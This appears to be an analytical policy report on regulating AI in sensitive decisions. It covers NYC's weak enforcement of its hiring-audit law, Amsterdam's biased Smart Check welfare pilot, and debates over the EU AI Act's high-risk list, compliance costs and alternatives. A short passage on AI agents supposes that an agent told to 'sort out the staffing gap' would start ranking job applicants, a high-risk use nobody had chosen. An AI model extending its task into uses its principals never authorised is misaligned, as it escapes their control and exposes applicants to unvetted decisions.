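New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had found one problem when it examined the audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

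The agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly. But it would not study why it received so few complaints, set up a process to look for violations nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the possible violations the comptroller had found. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, since the hotline lost most of the test calls and a rejected applicant can rarely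 tell that a tool is biased.

Enforcement may now improve. The agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money, more staff and a new research division, and it has made algorithmic decisions a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Tougher enforcement could make more employers post audits, but it would not fix the misleading measure or create a pass mark.

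### Impact assessments and registers

There is much less evidence on impact assessments. In 2026 the New York state comptroller found that New York City had started to assess the risks of AI used by its own agencies, but only on a "consultative or voluntary basis" (City & State, 2026). The city also relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used. Federal rules make assessments mandatory for high-impact AI, but immigration agents used the Mobile Fortify app for months before their agency had finished one. These cases show that agencies can skip or delay an assessment, but not whether a completed one prevents harm.

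Assessors also have no agreed standard for deciding that a system is too risky. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that the main AI frameworks put no number on "acceptable" risk and give no method for checking it. In aviation, by contrast, a flight control system's probability of failure must be no more than one in a billion per hour of operation.

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set a maximum failure rate for each kind of AI system. Testers would make many small random changes to a system's inputs and estimate how often it gives a wrong answer. This method suits automatic braking, their own example, because testers know when a car should brake. It would help less with asylum claims, where there may be no agreed right answer. It could also miss a bias that a system applies consistently, because small changes to the input would not make the bias disappear.

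Public registers at least show that a system exists, but the information in them can be misleading. The Dutch register entry for Smart Check, last changed by the Municipality of Amsterdam in September 2025, correctly marks the tool as out of use. Yet it still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. The pilot contradicted the accuracy claim and cast serious doubt on the fairness claim, but the entry gives no results and no reason for ending the project. It names three assessments but links to only one. The public learned what had happened mainly because journalists requested the records and the city released them.

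### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam did nearly everything that advocates of responsible AI recommend. It began designing its Smart Check model in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find a larger share of faulty applications. More than half of the city's investigations were finding no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser quoted in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

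The designers chose a model that adds up a separate contribution from each piece of data, so that staff could see what had raised a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid data, such as postcodes, that can stand in for ethnicity.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. To limit automation bias, it planned training and written instructions for staff.

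The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed the plan. Its feedback persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

Two months later, the city ran the first model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it measured fairness by the percentage of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so the non-Dutch rate was about 30% higher.

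This measure understated the gap for people who had done nothing wrong. Their chance of being flagged, the false positive rate, was about 70% higher if they were not Dutch.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

The city's data scientists then tried to correct the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. For applicants with a non-Western nationality, they gave less weight to applications that had warranted investigation and more to those that had not. They did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality. This weakened the link the model had learned between faulty applications and traits common among non-Western applicants.

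The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction did not help men, whom the model still wrongly flagged more often than women, and it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

### What the live pilot showed

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Elected city councillors had first heard about the project that March, after years of work on it.

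| Stage | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model in tests | Almost no gap | Men |
| Corrected model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also failed on efficiency. The model mostly led to more investigations, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

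Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for a flag too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, a far larger share than in the ordinary caseload. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Some of the 22% difference may have been due to chance. Suppose a model wrongly flagged 72 of 800 men and 88 of 800 women, which is also a 22% difference. A gap at least that large would appear about 18% of the time even if the model treated both sexes equally. If wrong flags were more common than in this example, a 22% difference would be less likely to arise by chance.

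Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He wanted about another year to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimated the total cost at roughly €535,000, including €35,000 for Deloitte.

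### Two readings of Smart Check

On one reading, the safeguards worked, because the city looked for bias, found it and stopped using the model before it had spent years screening the whole caseload. By contrast, Rotterdam had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and Sweden's agency kept its model after its own supervisory body had found fault with it.

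This reading overstates how well the safeguards before the pilot worked. The consultation removed some doubtful variables, and the bias test exposed one large gap. But the expert reviews, the impact assessments and the corrected test results all supported going ahead. Only the results from real applicants showed that the model did not work, and by then some of those people had gone through needless investigations. No rule required Groot Wassink to stop, either. He expected justified criticism from other parties, and an official under less public pressure might have granted the extra year.

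Critics conclude instead that careful design could not make the model fair. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, warned it that correcting the bias against migrants might leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off. Nobody has published figures for those smaller groups. But the correction widened the existing gap for full-time parents, and a new gap for women appeared in the pilot. De Zwart also objects to judging what people will do from data about their past, an objection that better test results would not address.

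The pilot is weak evidence that no welfare model could be fair, because Amsterdam tried only one model, trained it on labels that it admitted were subjective, and probably set the threshold too low. The researcher Hilde Weerts makes a narrower and more convincing criticism in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, arguing that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Tests on past cases can therefore rule out some bad models, but they cannot guarantee that a model will be fair to the next year's applicants. For that reason, a small, closely monitored pilot is more valuable than another assessment on paper, provided that someone has agreed in advance which results would end it.

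Discrimination continued after the pilot ended, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said that welfare recipients had always complained about it. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

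## Is a list of sensitive areas the right tool?

A list is a reasonable way to decide which suppliers must test and document their systems in advance, but a poor way to decide who gets an explanation or an appeal, because a tool that isn't on the list, or isn't AI at all, can do the same harm. Some critics want bans, others want lighter rules, and others want rules for every automated decision. The European Commission reviewed the EU's list for the first time in May 2026 and proposed no changes, but its evidence was too limited to settle the argument.

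### Weighing rights as risks

Rights advocates object to grading threats to rights at all. In their view, a right protects a person even when infringing it would benefit many others. If a border system wrongly sends one refugee in 10,000 back to torture, shorter queues for the other 9,999 do not make up for it. Yet the EU AI Act requires a provider only to reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable", and the provider is the first to judge whether it is. Gasiola and colleagues cite several scholars who hold that measuring the value of a fundamental right could be self-contradictory. Fry adds that the value judgements behind risk ratings tend to exclude marginalised groups.

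Gasiola and colleagues reply that the law already weighs rights against other interests. The Act bans emotion recognition at work, for example, but allows it for medical or safety reasons. On their reading, lawmakers first weighed the possible harm to rights against a system's purpose, and then the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation.

This is convincing for privacy, which a government may limit if it has a good enough reason, but not for the refugee, because EU law forbids returning anybody to torture, whatever the reason. Officials also mistakenly send people back to torture, so an absolute right doesn't rule out software that makes this mistake less often. But because the right is absolute, an authority can't excuse a flaw it knows about by saying that the software performs well on average.

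Advocates also want to ban some uses that the Act only lists. A 2025 European Commission consultation drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed further bans. Several wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration. The case for a ban is strongest where the method may not work, as with iBorderCtrl, which tried to detect lies from travellers' faces.

The Commission saw no immediate need for this ban, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk duties would fail to protect people. It could hardly have had such evidence, since those duties hadn't started. For a method as doubtful as lie detection, it would make more sense to forbid the use until the provider shows that it works.

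### Harmful uses off the list, harmless ones on it

According to Levy and Perl, the legal scholar Ebers finds the Act's risk categories predefined and inflexible, and notes that providers largely certify themselves. Around 20% of respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted to add uses or areas to the list, or to extend its entries. The table gives some suggestions from respondents and national governments.

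| Suggested use | Why the list may miss it |
|---|---|
| Screening tenants | The entry on credit covers creditworthiness, not suitability as a tenant |
| Deciding who can have a phone or energy contract | The benefits entry covers public services |
| Home, car or disability insurance | The insurance entry covers only life and health |
| Collecting debts | No entry mentions it |
| Companion and self-help chatbots | Most fit none of the entries |
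| Licences for driving, firearms or explosives | No entry mentions them |

The European Commission promised to monitor all of these. It found little evidence so far that the licences were as risky as the uses already on the list. Licences are an awkward case because the worst mistake would be to approve a firearms licence for a dangerous person. That person would have no reason to complain, so an explanation or an appeal would protect nobody, and only testing in advance would help.

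It is harder to show that the list burdens harmless systems. A small firm selling a simple, well-tested tool that ranks applicants for weekend jobs in one shop would have the same basic duties as a supplier like Workday. Defenders answer that the list is narrower than critics suggest. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, pointed out that the original proposal covered specific applications, not sectors. In education, for instance, it covered only tools that assess students or determine who gets a place.

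Critics also disagree about whether the list covers too much or too little. Levy and Perl cite Wachter, who blames industry lobbying for the broad exemptions under Article 6(3). A supplier with excellent test results may find those same exemptions too narrow.

A list clear enough to be predictable will produce some errors of both kinds. A more flexible test, like the one in the Council of Europe's treaty, could cover companion apps, but their developers would have to guess how seriously each country would take the risk.

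### What compliance costs

Industry mainly objects that the duties cost money and take time, so some useful tools never reach the people they could help. The Commission's figures date from 2021 and assume that an average AI system cost €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Estimated maximum cost per system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Provider |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Provider |
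| Information for users | €3,627 | Provider |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Provider |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Deployer |

These add up to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost, the percentage in the headline of DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. The cost table published with the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* has a much lower figure for providers, €6,000–7,000 per application.

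The difference arises because the Commission left out the cost of accuracy, which it assumed any competent company would pay anyway, and counted oversight separately because the user pays for it. That left €10,780. It then assumed that companies already did about a third of the remaining work. An outside assessment, where the law requires one, would add €3,000–7,500.

The Commission based its estimate of compliance costs for the whole economy on AI investment of up to €65 billion in 2025. If the rules covered all AI, compliance would cost 4–5% of that, or about €3 billion. The Commission expected only 5–15% of systems to be high-risk, which reduced the estimate to between €100 million and €500 million. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected the first version of this one but approved a revised version.

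The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, forecast far higher costs in ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021). It expected them to exceed €10 billion a year by 2025 and European AI investment to fall by 20%, according to Tech Monitor. The Commission called the costs "largely overstated" and said the forecast ignored how few systems would be high-risk.

The two sides disagreed partly about that share. Voss (2022), then a member of the European Parliament, gave the Commission's figure as 10% in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. He also doubted it, because the Act defined high-risk so broadly. But the share cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every system in Europe were high-risk, the Commission's method would give only about €3 billion a year, so the forecasts must also have differed on the cost per system or the amount of AI in use.

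One such difference was the cost of setting up a quality management system. The Center for Data Innovation included it and put the total for a small business with one high-risk product at up to €400,000. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left it out because they believed most AI companies already had such a system. CEPS called the Center's estimate too high, though it was defending figures from a study it had helped to write.

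Nobody can check either forecast yet, because the duties for listed uses have not begun. The assumptions are also out of date. A firm can now build a CV-ranking tool on an existing language model for perhaps €20,000, so €7,000 of compliance work would add 35%. The burden looks modest for larger projects. Amsterdam spent about €535,000 on Smart Check, so the full €29,277 would have added 5–6%.

The estimate for human oversight is probably too low for busy agencies. It is based on about a tenth of a full-time job, or roughly 170 hours a year. If a reviewer needs half an hour to examine a flag properly, that covers 340 flags a year. An agency with 5,000 flags a year would have to spend much more or accept hurried reviews.

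EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), an industry position paper, asked for a delay of at least 12 to 24 months, and companies got 16 months for the uses in Annex III. In its proposal to amend the Act, the Commission estimated, without a formal impact assessment, that the whole package could save €297–433 million. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises such estimates as simplistic and one-sided. Any claimant whom a faulty tool flags during the extra 16 months is also harmed.

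### Tools that could improve on human decisions

If regulation keeps a good tool out of use, people lose the benefits it would have brought. The best-known evidence comes from a study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues trained a model on New York City cases to predict which defendants would miss their court dates. In a simulation, releasing defendants according to the model's predictions either cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed appearances.

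Nobody could observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers compared stricter judges with more lenient ones who had similar cases. The simulation cannot show how judges would respond to a score, because no judge used the model.

Later studies looked at real decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, found that risk scores changed who received longer sentences, but it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. That leniency may have been deliberate, since many people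 think the young deserve less blame.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after 30 days.

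These results are a good reason not to ban AI in sensitive areas, but a weaker reason to drop the duties, because the AI Act permits such tools and researchers discovered the benefits only by measuring them. The bail results also differ enough between places that a court could not safely assume a tool would help its own judges. The duties do more damage when the benefit is small and the supplier has little money, since even a few thousand euros in compliance costs may then end a project.

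### General-purpose models and agents

The EU's AI Act classifies products by their intended purpose, but a chatbot can be used for almost anything. Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten. DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user determines the purpose, so the recruiter's firm may take on a provider's duties. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission instead expects the chatbot's maker to rule out such uses, and the Act's wording fits that reading better.

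Neither answer works well. If the maker rules out recruitment, the recruiter's firm has to document a model whose training data it has never seen. If the maker doesn't, it has to prepare one product for hiring, policing, benefits and every other listed use the product could plausibly serve. Most makers will presumably rule recruitment out. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how companies should divide these duties. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting even its guidelines on classification.

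AI agents make the problem worse. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when somebody deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. Claude lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

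Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but better performance doesn't solve the classification problem. If a manager tells a competent agent to "sort out the staffing gap", it might book temporary workers one day and rank job applicants the next, because that is the sensible way to finish the task. The agent would then be serving a high-risk purpose that nobody had chosen in advance.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with further duties for the makers of those that pose "systemic" risks. Those rules deal with the dangers of the model as a whole and don't help a rejected applicant find out why an employer turned her down. The use still matters more to her than the technology, but the expectation that the maker will settle the use beforehand fits a chatbot badly. A rule that depends on what the employer does with the output, such as Colorado's, suits it better.

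### Harmful software that isn't AI

The Act covers only AI, as the European Commission confirms, so it probably wouldn't apply to a scheme like Robodebt. This limit also creates a bad incentive, because a benefits agency could escape the high-risk duties by replacing a trained model with a crude table of points, even if the table wrongly flagged more people.

There are sensible reasons to limit the rules to AI. Requirements about training data make little sense for software that has none, and an auditor can read a fixed rule line by line, though that only helps if somebody does so and the agency listens. But a person with a false debt needs to know where it came from, whether a neural network or a spreadsheet produced it. The technical duties can reasonably apply only to AI, but the case for limiting notice, explanation and appeal in the same way is weak.

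### The Commission's review of the list

The European Commission's report, COM(2026) 234, is the first official attempt to test the list against events. Officials sorted 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The numbers in the table are calculated from the Commission's rounded shares.

| Group of incidents | Share of the total | Approximate number |
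|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | Under 1,900 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices and self-driving cars | 10% | 380 |
| Examined closely for possible bans | 20% | 760 |
| Examined closely because they fell in an Annex III area | 10% | 380 |
| Unlabelled deepfakes and hypothetical risks | The rest | Over 380 |

A "substantial portion" of the incidents in the Annex III areas probably matched a use already on the list, such as those involving tools that scanned CVs or an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefits for fraud. But a "considerable number" did not clearly match any listed use. The Commission gave no exact figures because the database's summaries were often too short to classify an incident reliably.

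Many of the unmatched incidents were political disinformation campaigns, mostly deepfakes. These come under the heading of justice and democratic processes, but they have little in common with a score used to cut someone's benefits. The unmatched incidents are therefore poor evidence that the list misses harmful decisions about individuals. The Commission also judged some unlisted uses, such as cameras that detect traffic offences, less risky than the listed ones because the penalties are usually milder.

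The review proposed no change to Annex III. Many national governments had said that changes would be premature before the duties applied, and most respondents to the consultation did not want to remove any use. The review could not have recommended a ninth area in any case, because the Commission has until August 2028 to review the areas themselves. It did identify a possible gap in the bans, which the new ban on AI-made sexual images has since filled.

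### What incident reports can't show

The OECD database uses AI to collect incidents from public sources, mostly news stories, so it can miss harms that go unreported. Journalists notice a fake video of a president within hours, but a claimant who loses her benefits may never learn that software flagged her. Sweden's welfare agency used its model in 2017, but the model's bias became widely known only in 2024.

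This can make the less common of two problems look more common. Suppose there are 100 harmful deepfakes and 1,000 wrongful benefit decisions, and the press reports half of the deepfakes but only 1% of the benefit decisions. The database would then contain 50 deepfakes and 10 benefit decisions, although the wrongful benefit decisions were ten times as common.

A count also gives a single fake video as much weight as a fraud model that scores a whole city. It does not include the total number of uses, so readers cannot calculate a rate of harm from it. Many of the incidents happened outside Europe, and the Commission warns that the database is incomplete and not fully verified.

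The data are even less useful for finding uses that don't belong on the list, because a listed use that gets no news coverage may be safe, rare or secret. Regulators would learn more from random checks of decisions, like the ones that exposed the Swedish model, and from the incident reports that providers must file once the duties apply. Police and border systems will remain hard to study because of the security exemptions.

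### Bans, sector law, liability and general rules

No alternative deals well with every problem, as three examples show.

| Approach | Biased hiring tool | Fixed rule that creates false debts | Lie detector at a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's list | Requires testing before sale | Probably doesn't apply | Allows it if it meets the requirements |
| Ban | Would also stop fair tools | Works only if lawmakers foresee the rule | Stops it |
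| Sector law | Works if a regulator can demand test results | Works if welfare law requires proof of each debt | Depends on border law |
| Liability | Applicants must find evidence of bias | Pays victims, often years later | Travellers may not know about the score |
| Rules for all automated decisions | Gives explanations but may not reveal the bias | Applies | Applies if the score influences a decision enough |

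Bans are appropriate for methods that don't work and for uses that no test result could justify. They require little paperwork, but their wording can leave large gaps, as the word "solely" does in the ban on crime prediction.

Sector-specific laws let specialists write rules that a general AI law would be unlikely to include, such as Medicare's rules for insurers. In 2021 the Commission decided against relying on separate sector laws because they might define AI differently, overlap and take years to pass. That is a fair concern for a company that sells one tool in several sectors, but it matters less to a welfare agency, which mostly has to follow welfare law.

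Liability costs careful companies less, since they pay only if they cause harm. But victims need evidence, and the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* have spent years trying to get it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made such evidence easier to get, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who has wrongly lost a benefit or a job would usually have to rely on other law.

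Rules for all automated decisions would cover unlisted uses and simple software. Their cost depends on which duties they contain. The Commission estimated that extending its technical requirements to all AI would cost around €3 billion, plus €1–3 billion for outside checks, several times as much as its high-risk approach. Notice, explanation and appeal should cost much less per system because they don't require testing or certification. These duties would still need a threshold so that people couldn't demand human review of minor decisions, such as film recommendations.

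These rights can't replace testing, however, because they do little to uncover hidden bias, which is the main weakness of Colorado's new law. Lawmakers could do both by using a list to decide which systems need testing before use, and giving anyone who faces a significant automated decision the right to an explanation and an appeal. An applicant for a flat would then have that right even if tenant screening was not on the list.
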